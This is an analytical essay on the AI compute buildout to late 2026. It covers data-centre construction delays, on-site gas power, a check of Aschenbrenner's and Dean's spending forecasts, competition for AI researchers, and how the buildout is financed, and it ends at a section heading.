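Chip installation has since become quicker. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months after receiving hardware to start earning money from it. By late 2025 it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

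Outsiders can follow most of this construction in satellite photographs, because the chips turn their electricity into heat and the cooling equipment is too big to hide. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site can use by counting its chillers and fans, then checks the estimate against permits and company statements. It assumes a building will be working 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the power or cooling equipment is missing. The cooling estimates could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, but they were within a factor of 1.5 wherever they could be checked.

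A grid connection can take longer than all the other steps combined. Cleanview reports waits of more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. A data centre that relied on the grid there could sit finished for years before it got power, so access to power usually determines how soon very large sites can open.

### Gas turbines instead of the grid

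Utilities told SpaceXAI that its first site in Memphis would have to wait years for power, so the company brought in mobile gas generators and built the data centre in four months. For its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, it put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests it may have done this because it could get approval there sooner.

Other builders have copied the idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI's partners are building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generating capacity for Stargate. This is one reason so many sites are in Texas, which has plenty of gas and, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, less "red tape".

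On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it needs turbines, a gas pipeline and an air permit, any of which can cause delays. According to Cleanview, New Mexico blocked the pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt plant at one Stargate site, which will probably miss its 2027 opening as a result. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt plant that would supply a data centre for Microsoft. If every project with a signed tenant kept to its schedule, about 13 gigawatts of data centres with their own power would be running by the end of 2027, but Cleanview doubts that will happen.

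Turbines are also scarce. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a copy of a news article on neonvagabond.xyz, reports that the backlog for new turbines extends into the early 2030s and that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data-centre connections because it couldn't keep up. A copied article is a weak source for either claim, but a long backlog would explain why builders combine many small units. According to Cleanview, the two gas plants for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio have a total of 60 generating units, including piston engines, with a combined rating of 400 megawatts.

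Local objections can also slow a project by delaying the same permits. People who live nearby bear the noise, exhaust and traffic, and most of the jobs end when construction does. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will support 7,500 construction jobs but only 1,000 permanent ones, according to Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*, describes the strain on the small town beside the site. But so far, the documented delays at the largest sites have come more from power supply and permits than from protests.

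### Five sites that were due in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted when five American sites would each pass a gigawatt of total power. Most later figures are for IT power, which excludes cooling and other overheads. The table therefore multiplies IT power by 1.3, a typical ratio of total to IT power, to estimate when each site passed a gigawatt.

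| Site | Predicted month | Estimated month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | February or March 2026 | 1–2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, if at all | Still at about 0.8 GW in November | Over 8 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | April 2027, projected | 11 months |
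| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

All five were late, even though Epoch AI made its predictions when most of the sites were well under way. Forecasters who use opening dates that companies announced before construction should expect longer delays.

SpaceXAI still built Colossus 2 very quickly. It began clearing land at the end of February 2025, had 239 megawatts of IT power in October and reached 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026. SemiAnalysis had thought the site could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 megawatts, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, but it took about eight months. The site has since reached 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's latest ranking, and a third building should raise it to about 1.5 gigawatts early in 2027.

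At Abilene the developer put up eight similar buildings in stages, each with 103 megawatts of IT power. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, but Oracle's statement a month later implied that only the first two were working. Oracle said in September that it had handed over six. The last two probably opened around the start of November, an estimate based on how long the earlier buildings took. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took the 900 megawatts next door.

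Prometheus is the clearest case of buildings being finished before their power supply. To save time, Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents. By the end of August 2026, twelve tents in the north of the site looked finished, but none had a working power plant. In *Meta Prometheus*, Epoch AI expects the plant for six of them to start in late 2026 and the plant for the other six to start in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after Meta finished the tents.

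The waiting tents also show where satellite estimates can go wrong. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had about 680,000 H100-equivalents as of mid-May, close to the record for any site. Its estimate for the same date is now 419,000, because it counts some of the tents as built but not yet operating. In August, it used infrared drone footage to check which tents were warm.

Hyperion will be much larger but has taken longer to start. Meta began clearing the land in December 2024, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the first 1.6 gigawatts of IT power will come into use in January 2028. The grid should be able to supply the site about a year earlier, from December 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg wants "tens of gigawatts this decade" in pursuit of superintelligence, and Louisiana's announcement gives 5 gigawatts for this campus alone. Epoch AI has so far found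 no concrete evidence of that much capacity at the site. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, 5 gigawatts would cost about $220 billion, so the announced "more than $50 billion" must leave out most of the chips.

### Dollars, chips and watts

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to a million around 2026, ten million around 2028 and a hundred million around 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity. He also projected that world investment in AI would double every year from about $150 billion in 2024.

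Dean (2025) based the projection in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement to *AI 2027*, on the supply of chips. He expected chip efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and chip production, limited by packaging and memory, by a factor of 1.65. Together, these would increase the world's stock of AI compute by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

| | Situational Awareness, 2024 | Dean, 2025 | Outcome or latest estimate |
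|---|---|---|---|
| World AI spending in 2026 | $500 billion | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| World AI spending in 2027 | Over $1 trillion | $1 trillion | Roughly $1 trillion on Nvidia-based sites alone |
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | No figure | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2026 | No figure | 40 million | 40–60 million sold |
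| World AI power in 2025 | No figure | 15 GW | 13–18 GW |
| World AI power in 2026 | 24 GW on average | 29 GW | About 40 GW of capacity, drawing 24–32 GW |
| Largest site around 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | No figure | 1.5 million, 1.6 GW |
| Largest site around 2028 | 10 million, 10 GW | No figure | 4.1 million, 2 GW, projected for January 2028 |

Several of the outcomes are estimates. Epoch AI expected compute to double or triple during 2026, which would raise the total from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to 40–60 million. The 2025 power figure comes from multiplying the number of chips running by OpenAI's ratio of 1.9 gigawatts per 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives only a lower bound for power, 10 gigawatts.

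The figure of 40 gigawatts for 2026 is the roughest. Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. The 86 sites it tracked in September held about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. If the 99 sites hold about half, worldwide capacity is roughly 40 gigawatts. Data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

Both forecasters underestimated spending in 2026. The largest cloud and internet companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of American GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. The best guide to spending in 2027 is Nvidia's forecast of about $740 billion in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that hardware accounts for $30 billion of every $44 billion that a data centre costs, so that revenue would imply about $1.1 trillion of spending,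 or somewhat less because Nvidia also sells other products. This figure excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips. Money could still run short, since Epoch AI expected capital expenditure at the largest cloud and internet companies to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026.

Some of the extra money bought no extra computing. Dean expected an H100-equivalent to cost $20,000 in 2026, including its share of the data centre, and to need 700 watts. At Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus, each one cost $31,000–33,000 and needed about 1,100 watts. The average over all new chips is probably lower, because Google makes its own more cheaply. At $31,000 each, the 25 million H100-equivalents that Dean projected for 2026 would have cost $775 billion instead of $500 billion. Power stations planned from his chip count and wattage would have supplied too little electricity.

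Aschenbrenner's figures for the largest cluster have been right so far. He projected 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2024, and Colossus 1 had that many running in September of that year. Colossus 2 has passed his figure for 2026, but three companies share it, so none of them can use all of it to train a single model. Abilene, which has about a million H100-equivalents for OpenAI alone, is closer to what he had in mind.

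Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster will probably be late. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, it will rise from 1.6 gigawatts in November 2026 to 10 gigawatts around the start of 2029 and 100 gigawatts in late 2031. Because chips are also improving, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and at that rate it would reach ten million H100-equivalents in mid-2028. Construction plans are behind this trend. Hyperion should have only 4.1 million in January 2028, when the trend would give about six million. Aschenbrenner allowed that companies might train one model across many sites, which would make the size of any one site matter less.

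He also argued that power would limit the buildout more than chips, and that natural gas would be the quickest remedy. The tents at Prometheus support his claim about power, and the rush for turbines supports his claim about gas. But Nvidia has little left to sell for 2027 and memory is also scarce, so chips have limited the buildout more than he expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds his predictions for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

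Dean's most ambitious projection, which can't be checked yet, was that the leading AI company would have 15–20 million H100-equivalents and about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its total would have to grow 3 to 3.4 times in both 2026 and 2027. It had been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. The projection is therefore plausible if OpenAI's suppliers deliver on time, but the suppliers of the five sites above did not.

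### What a good spending forecast leaves open

These successes are only weak evidence that superintelligence is near, because spending could have grown about as much even if it were far off. *Situational Awareness* supports its own numbers with a forecast by the chipmaker AMD that implied over $700 billion of AI spending by 2027. Aschenbrenner remarked that AMD was surely much less convinced than he was that AGI was coming. AMD could have reached a figure similar to his just by expecting customers to want more chips.

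Suppose that in 2024 someone gave superintelligence by 2028 a 30% chance. She thought spending would approach $1 trillion with 90% probability if superintelligence was that close, and with 60% probability if it wasn't. When she sees the spending, her 30% should rise to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

If she had considered such spending only 20% likely without superintelligence, the answer would be 66%. So the size of the update depends on how surprising the spending would be if AI were useful but ordinary. AMD's forecast suggests it would not be very surprising. A large shortfall would have been more informative, because if companies had built a tenth of what Aschenbrenner projected, an early date that depends on large clusters would have been much harder to defend.

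Dean makes a similar distinction in his forecast. He describes his projections of chip production and of who gets the chips as relatively independent of the *AI 2027* scenario, while those for how the leading company uses its compute depend far more on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario. So far, outsiders can check mainly the projections of chip production and distribution.

Much of the money also pays for compute that the leading AI developers don't use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. The five developers with the most compute, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half in total. The rest ran things like advertising systems, image generators and smaller companies' models. A forecaster can therefore be right about total spending but know little about how much of it brings superintelligence closer.

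### The last date to order

A company that wants a new gigawatt by a given date can use the building times at these sites to work out when to start. Colossus 2 took about 15.5 months from land clearing to more than a gigawatt of total power, Abilene took 29, and Hyperion should take a little over 36. The table gives the latest month in which the company could start clearing land.

| Building pace | Running by mid-2027 | Running by end of 2027 | Running by mid-2028 | Running by end of 2028 |
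|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | March 2026 | September 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| Abilene | February 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Hyperion | June 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |

The company has to decide even earlier, because it must first find land, negotiate for power and apply for permits. If that takes six months, the deadline for deciding to build a gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2027 was March 2026, and the deadline for the end of 2028 is March 2027. Both dates assume the pace of Colossus 2, which few companies could match, because SpaceXAI started next to an existing building and SpaceXAI supplied its own power. At Abilene's pace, the deadlines were February 2025 and February 2026.

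So a company that changed its plans on 5 November 2026, when METR published its report on Anthropic, could not have a new gigawatt site before about August 2028. It could get smaller amounts of capacity sooner. Colossus 2 had its first 239 megawatts less than eight months after land clearing began, and a company can also add a building to an existing site or outbid someone else for capacity that is nearly ready. A site could provide a gigawatt in 2027 only if construction had begun by September 2026, and in most cases a year or more before that.

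## Competition for researchers

A company that can't get a new gigawatt of compute in 2027 can try to get more out of the chips it has by hiring people who know how to train models efficiently. This is the simplest explanation of why AI companies pay a few researchers so much. If a company spends $50 billion a year on compute and a researcher makes all of it 2% more efficient, the gain is equivalent to $1 billion of compute. The company could pay the researcher $100 million and still gain far more than it spent.

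The example leaves out that the company has to make its offer before it knows whether the researcher will find anything, and that a colleague might have found the same improvement a few months later. If the chance of success is 10% and colleagues would have found it six months later, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $50 million. Some improvements also help only with training, not with the chips that serve customers. And the company only has to pay the researcher more than she could get elsewhere, not all that she is worth to it.

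A short timeline raises the price companies will pay for researchers with good ideas, because competitors eventually copy those ideas. If copying an idea takes a year and the race to superintelligence lasts two, the company that had it first has an advantage for half the race and may still be ahead at the end. In a ten-year race, competitors will have caught up long before the end.

A company that expects superintelligence soon expects to need its researchers for less time. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock awards vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. A researcher who joined in late 2026, expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, might wonder whether the company would still need her when most of her shares vested.

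Companies also pay to keep researchers away from competitors. 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. If a researcher's work is worth $50 million to a company, and the researcher would cost it another $50 million by working for a competitor, the company should be willing to pay up to $100 million.

Much of the knowledge companies are bidding for exists only in researchers' heads. Researchers call the details of how to train a model, such as its size and mix of data, a "recipe", and they learn which recipes fail mostly by trying them. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that a full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so a wrong choice can waste more than several researchers earn in a year. A headhunter told the outlet that only about 200 people in China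 could lead a large pre-training run, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. A number in the hundreds is plausible because few companies have enough chips for anyone to get this experience, though headhunters benefit from making talent sound scarce.

### Meta's recruitment drive

In June 2025 Meta spent about $14 billion on a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work, as Wilkins recounts in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers to researchers himself. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between leading AI companies from January 2025 to late August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Thirteen of those 24 moves took place in June 2025, including those of all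 three members of OpenAI's Zurich office.

The press often puts Meta's largest offers at $100 million. Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to that amount, according to the French article *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said the offers were real, and cheap compared with the value the companies were creating. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. All three could be describing the same offers if most of the money was stock that employees would receive over several years.

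Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* quotes him as saying Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", by which he meant commitment to Anthropic's mission. By August 2025, Meta had hired at least two people from Anthropic.

The people who stayed have also done very well financially. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. At that price, about 600 of its 5,300 employees each held shares worth more than $100 million, according to an outside estimate in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. The head of the firm behind the estimate said few employees leave because they know how much money they would lose. Many of them would have lost money by accepting Meta's offer, though Amodei may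 still be right about their motives.

Meta has had trouble keeping researchers. Yann LeCun left to found his own company, and by June 2026 OpenAI had hired a researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). 宁 cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, though the new hires may have been better researchers than those who left.

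Publicly reported moves in 2026 were more often to OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, Google lost two of its best-known researchers within two days, according to the recruitment site Zero G Talent. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper of Google DeepMind went to Anthropic. Shazeer co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### Reported offers and confirmed pay

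The best-documented pay figures are far below $100 million. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* takes its figures from forms that American employers must file when they hire foreign workers. The Anthropic figure below comes from the company's share prospectus, as reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The figure for top Chinese pay comes from ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

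| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | Meta's largest offers, 2025 | Statements by competitors, partly disputed by Meta |
| $2.8 million a year | Top AI specialists in China, 2026 | Chinese press report |
| $1.5 million | Average stock pay per OpenAI employee, 2025 | Financial records seen by the Wall Street Journal |
| $1.3 million a year | Average cost per Anthropic employee, at the rate of July–September 2026 | Company filing |
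| $245,000–685,000 a year | Base salary of OpenAI research scientists | Federal filings |

The averages include sales and office staff, so they are a poor guide to the pay of the most sought-after researchers. Stock made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in that quarter, and its eventual value to an employee can differ greatly from the cost in the accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic's staff held options to buy shares for $2.89 on average, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At the $83 flotation price, 1.25 million such options would be worth about $100 million before tax. Someone who joined in 2026 would have received shares at a much higher valuation, so a junior employee hired in 2023 may well be richer than a senior one hired in 2026.

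### Start-ups funded on a reputation

Investors have put similar sums into companies started by researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Within about three months it had raised $1 billion, when it had around ten employees and no product. That was about $100 million per employee, although much of the money was for chips. In 2025 it raised about $2 billion more at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

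Investors could justify such a valuation without much confidence in the company. If Safe Superintelligence would be worth $2 trillion after building superintelligence first, and nothing otherwise, a 1.6% chance of success justifies $32 billion, ignoring the years of waiting and the shares it would have to sell to later investors. But its researchers can leave, as Daniel Gross, another co-founder and its first chief executive, did when he went to Meta in 2025.

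The forecasting company FutureSearch expects new AI companies to be slow to add senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind despite having plenty of money, because many researchers' contracts bar them from joining a competitor for 6 to 12 months and many founders want small teams. One example from 2026 is Reflection AI, whose founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both came from DeepMind. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection has about 320 staff and cites a report of a $25 billion valuation, or about $78 million per employee, but it could identify only a few senior researchers there who had come from those three companies.

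### Chips as part of the offer

A researcher who has to wait for chips gets less done, so companies also compete on compute per researcher. In July 2025, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's new laboratory would have more compute per researcher than any competitor. In the earlier example, a researcher spends four weeks of a ten-week project waiting for experiments. If a new employer had enough chips to halve that wait, she could finish six or seven projects a year instead of five. Only a few companies can offer experience of training on ten thousand chips or more, and that experience makes her more valuable to the next employer.

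Promising chips to recruits ties hiring to the buildout. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 H100s, or 100 chips each. If it hires 250 more people and buys no chips, everyone's share falls to 80. To keep its promise to the recruits without taking chips from existing staff, it needs 25,000 more chips. At the earlier round figure of $54,000 per chip, including the building, these cost $1.35 billion, or $5.4 million per recruit. That is more than a year's pay for all but the most expensive hires.

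Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for research and its own use in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. That is at least $1.1 million over six months for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September. The amount per researcher must be considerably higher, since many of those people work in sales or other jobs.

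Large computing clusters don't guarantee that researchers will stay. According to ChinaTechNews, such clusters were one of the attractions of China's big internet companies, yet more than 100 senior engineers and executives left those companies in a year. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model-building team, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, which also has a large chip budget. Others went to start-ups or to firms in traditional industries that wanted to use AI.

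### Whether AI is replacing researchers

As AI takes over more of the research, companies will probably spend a smaller share of their research budgets on salaries and a larger share on chips to run AI researchers. Whether they also employ fewer people depends on how much more research they want. If AI makes each researcher three times as productive, a company that wants twice as much research needs a third fewer researchers, but one that wants six times as much needs twice as many.

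Anthropic has disclosed enough to test this. The table compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The staff number and compute bill for 2025 are calculated from the growth rates in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Each quarterly compute bill is the bill for the first nine months of the year minus the bill for the first half.

| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
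| Employees at end of quarter | About 2,000 | 5,300 | 2.7 times |
| Staff costs | $0.49 billion | $1.71 billion | 3.5 times |
| Compute | About $2.0 billion | About $9.8 billion | 4.8 times |
| Compute per dollar of staff costs | $4.20 | $5.70 | 1.4 times |

Spending has moved towards compute on these figures, but the accounts leave out a lot of stock pay. Anthropic couldn't record the cost of its restricted shares until it went public, and the charge due on that day was $8.2 billion, according to the French article. Staff costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $4.8 billion without it. If the whole charge belonged to those months, Anthropic spent about $1.40 on compute for every dollar on staff, instead of $3.90. Some of the charge must belong to other periods, so the true figure is between the two, and the accounting may explain part of the apparent shift towards compute.

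Anthropic's use of its own AI is growing much faster than its payroll. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the monthly value of this use first exceeded the company's staff costs in April 2026, and that it rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently grown at the same rate, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

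However, Anthropic valued this use at the prices it charges customers and excluded stock from staff costs. Customers pay about seven times what it costs to serve them, and counting stock would nearly triple the cost of staff. With both corrections, Claude's work would have had to double about four more times to cost as much as the staff. At one doubling a month, that would happen in August or September.

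Anthropic still hired throughout this period. Its pool of researchers grew by about 150% in a year, almost as fast as its total staff, according to figures cited by 宁. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and to expand research, among other areas, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Reuters couldn't verify the plan. Early in the year, Altman had said that OpenAI would "dramatically slow down" hiring.

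Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job postings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Other roles therefore fell from 83% to 69% of Anthropic's postings, but their number would still have risen if total postings grew by more than about 20%. Postings are also a poor guide to how many people a company hires, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none.

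Anthropic was clearly hiring more researchers in 2026, OpenAI probably was, and Meta was roughly replacing those it lost. This is only weak evidence against the early forecasts. As long as people still make the most important decisions in AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, better AI makes those people more valuable, because each can direct more work and more chips. 宁 argues that the highest pay goes to whoever is at the current bottleneck and disappears when the bottleneck moves. If so, researchers' pay could keep rising until shortly before an SAR arrives and then fall quickly, so high pay in 2026 is compatible with an SAR arriving in 2027 or decades later.

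## Who pays for the buildout, and what a late arrival would cost

Most of the cost of the buildout is chips and buildings, with salaries a small part, and the chips and buildings have to be paid for before customers pay for the computing. So far much of the money has come from the older businesses of large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. JPMorgan expects those companies' capital expenditure to exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027 and their operations to bring in more than $900 billion in cash, according to Fortune (2026). If both figures are about right, the companies will be about $200 billion short before dividends.

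They can borrow the difference, sell shares or get someone else to own the data centres. JPMorgan forecasts $5.5 trillion of AI investment worldwide by 2030 and expects debt to pay for $4.1 trillion of it, about three-quarters, according to finanzen.ch's *Billionenschwere KI-Investitionen* (2026). Lenders expect repayment on fixed dates, whether or not demand for AI has arrived by then.

### Who loses under each kind of financing

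When a large company builds with its own cash and demand comes late, its shareholders bear the loss through lower profits. If it has issued bonds, it has to repay them from its other businesses, so bondholders lose only if the whole company gets into trouble. JPMorgan expects high-grade corporate bonds to supply over $2.1 trillion for data centres in five years. Governments are also borrowing heavily, which gives bond investors more bargaining power, according to Mint's *AI’s trillion-dollar infrastructure bet*.

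Lenders take more risk when they finance a single data centre. A developer often sets up a special-purpose company, which owns the site and does nothing else. This company borrows from banks, bond buyers or private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly. It repays them from the rent. If the rent stops, lenders can usually take the site but can't claim the developer's other assets. JPMorgan arranged two such construction loans, worth $9.6 billion, for the Stargate site at Abilene. In June 2026 it led the sale of a $4.25 billion bond for a Texas data centre belonging to the company Hut 8. Debt financed 95% of the project, a record for a bond of this kind.

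The lease largely determines how soon lenders are in danger. A cloud company that has rented a data centre for 20 years must keep paying even if it no longer needs the building. If it can leave after five, the lenders may have to find a new tenant when other landlords are also looking for one. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's campus in Ohio shift some of this risk from the landlord to Nvidia.

Suppliers also invest directly in their customers. In late 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia were expected to invest a combined total of more than $15 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend tens of billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Critics call such deals circular. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia gets its money back, reports $10 billion of revenue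 and owns shares in the customer. The chips cost Nvidia only about $2.5 billion to make. But when Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash, as in 2026, the investment costs it close to $10 billion. If the customer fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a buyer of its chips.

| Source of money | Who loses first if demand is late | Who may lose next |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's cash flow | Its shareholders | Suppliers, if it cuts later orders |
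| A large company's bonds | Its shareholders | Bondholders, if the whole company can't pay |
| Loans to a special-purpose company | The tenant, while its lease lasts | The site's owners, then its lenders |
| A supplier's investment in a customer | The supplier's shareholders | The supplier's own suppliers |
| A sale of new shares | Whoever bought the shares | Landlords and suppliers with unpaid contracts |

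Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 was the largest on record. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the valuation as $1.5 trillion, including staff options and restricted stock. Anthropic itself received about $105 billion, less than an eighth of the $900.9 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) says it disclosed. Customers or later investors will have to cover the rest, except for any commitments Anthropic can cancel.

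Selling shares is the safest way for an AI company to finance a buildout when the date of superintelligence is uncertain, because shareholders take on the uncertainty and can't ask for their money back. Anthropic's shares rose to $115.10 on their first day, 19 November, fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $91.88 two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). Pension savers may also end up holding the shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that a failure could threaten Americans' retirements and the financial system, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83, Raises Up to $89.6B at $1.5T Valuation*.

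### What customers would have to spend

In November 2026 JPMorgan's private bank estimated how much AI customers would have to spend to justify all this. Lebanon24's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تحتاج 3 تريليونات دولار سنوياً… مَن سيدفع؟* relays the main assumptions. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $40 billion to build. If customers use about 71% of its capacity, it needs roughly $11 billion of revenue a year to pay its running costs, recover the cost of the equipment and give investors their return. The bank expects the world to have about 129 gigawatts of advanced data centres by 2029, so their owners need

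129 × $11 billion = $1.4 trillion a year

Much of this revenue would come from AI companies that rent the computing and resell it as finished services. The bank assumes that these companies need to keep about half of what customers pay them, so the customers have to spend twice as much:

$1.4 trillion / 0.5 = $2.8 trillion a year

The bank's own figure is $2.87 trillion, and Lebanon24 rounds the two totals to $1.5 trillion and $3 trillion. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026) says customers would have to reach this level in the early 2030s.

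The bank also estimates that they could be spending about $3.57 trillion by then. That is $700 billion more than the data centres need to break even, so they would still do so if the estimate were a fifth too high. Businesses account for $2.5 trillion of the estimate, a figure that assumes about 63% of the world's knowledge workers use paid AI services. At present AI helps with only about 6% of working hours in the United States, and 1% of companies account for 80% of the AI spending that the payments firm Ramp observes.

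The consumer estimate is harder to follow. Lebanon24 gives a total of about $750 billion, but 400 million subscribers paying $13 a month would bring in only $62 billion a year. Adding the $540 billion the bank expects from advertising still leaves almost $150 billion unexplained, though some detail may have been lost in the retelling.

Another risk is that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so total spending grows only if the amount customers buy rises faster than prices fall. JPMorgan also has an interest in the outcome because it earns fees from arranging data-centre loans, but it has been fairly open about the danger. It told clients in a report that the boom will continue only if "investors like you" cover the gap between spending and revenue, according to Spear's' *J.P. Morgan*.

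### How many years a chip lasts

JPMorgan assumes that AI chips last five years, which strongly affects the result because chips are the largest cost. Goldman Sachs assumes that an Nvidia processor costs $80,500 with its share of the server and draws three kilowatts, and that cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the power. A gigawatt then runs about 278,000 processors, worth $22.4 billion. At Goldman Sachs' prices, the building and new power supply cost another $17.5 billion, for a total of about $40 billion, the same as JPMorgan's figure.

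Accountants spread the price of a chip over the years its owner expects to use it. The gigawatt's chips reduce the owner's reported profit by $3.7 billion a year if it expects to use them for six years, and by $7.5 billion a year if it expects three. The owner has paid the same amount either way, so a company can report higher profits now by assuming that its chips will last longer. If it assumes six years and the chips become useless after three, it has to record the remaining $11.2 billion as a loss all at once.

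The owner of a site with limited power may do better to replace working chips with more efficient ones, which would shorten a chip's useful life. But H100 rents rose in 2026, when the design was four years old, and older chips can still run smaller models and less urgent jobs. That evidence comes from a shortage, though, when customers will rent almost anything. If demand came late, customers could choose the chips that were cheapest to run, and old ones would lose their value sooner. A five-year life is therefore most doubtful if demand is late, which is the case lenders need to worry about.

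### One year's delay for ten gigawatts

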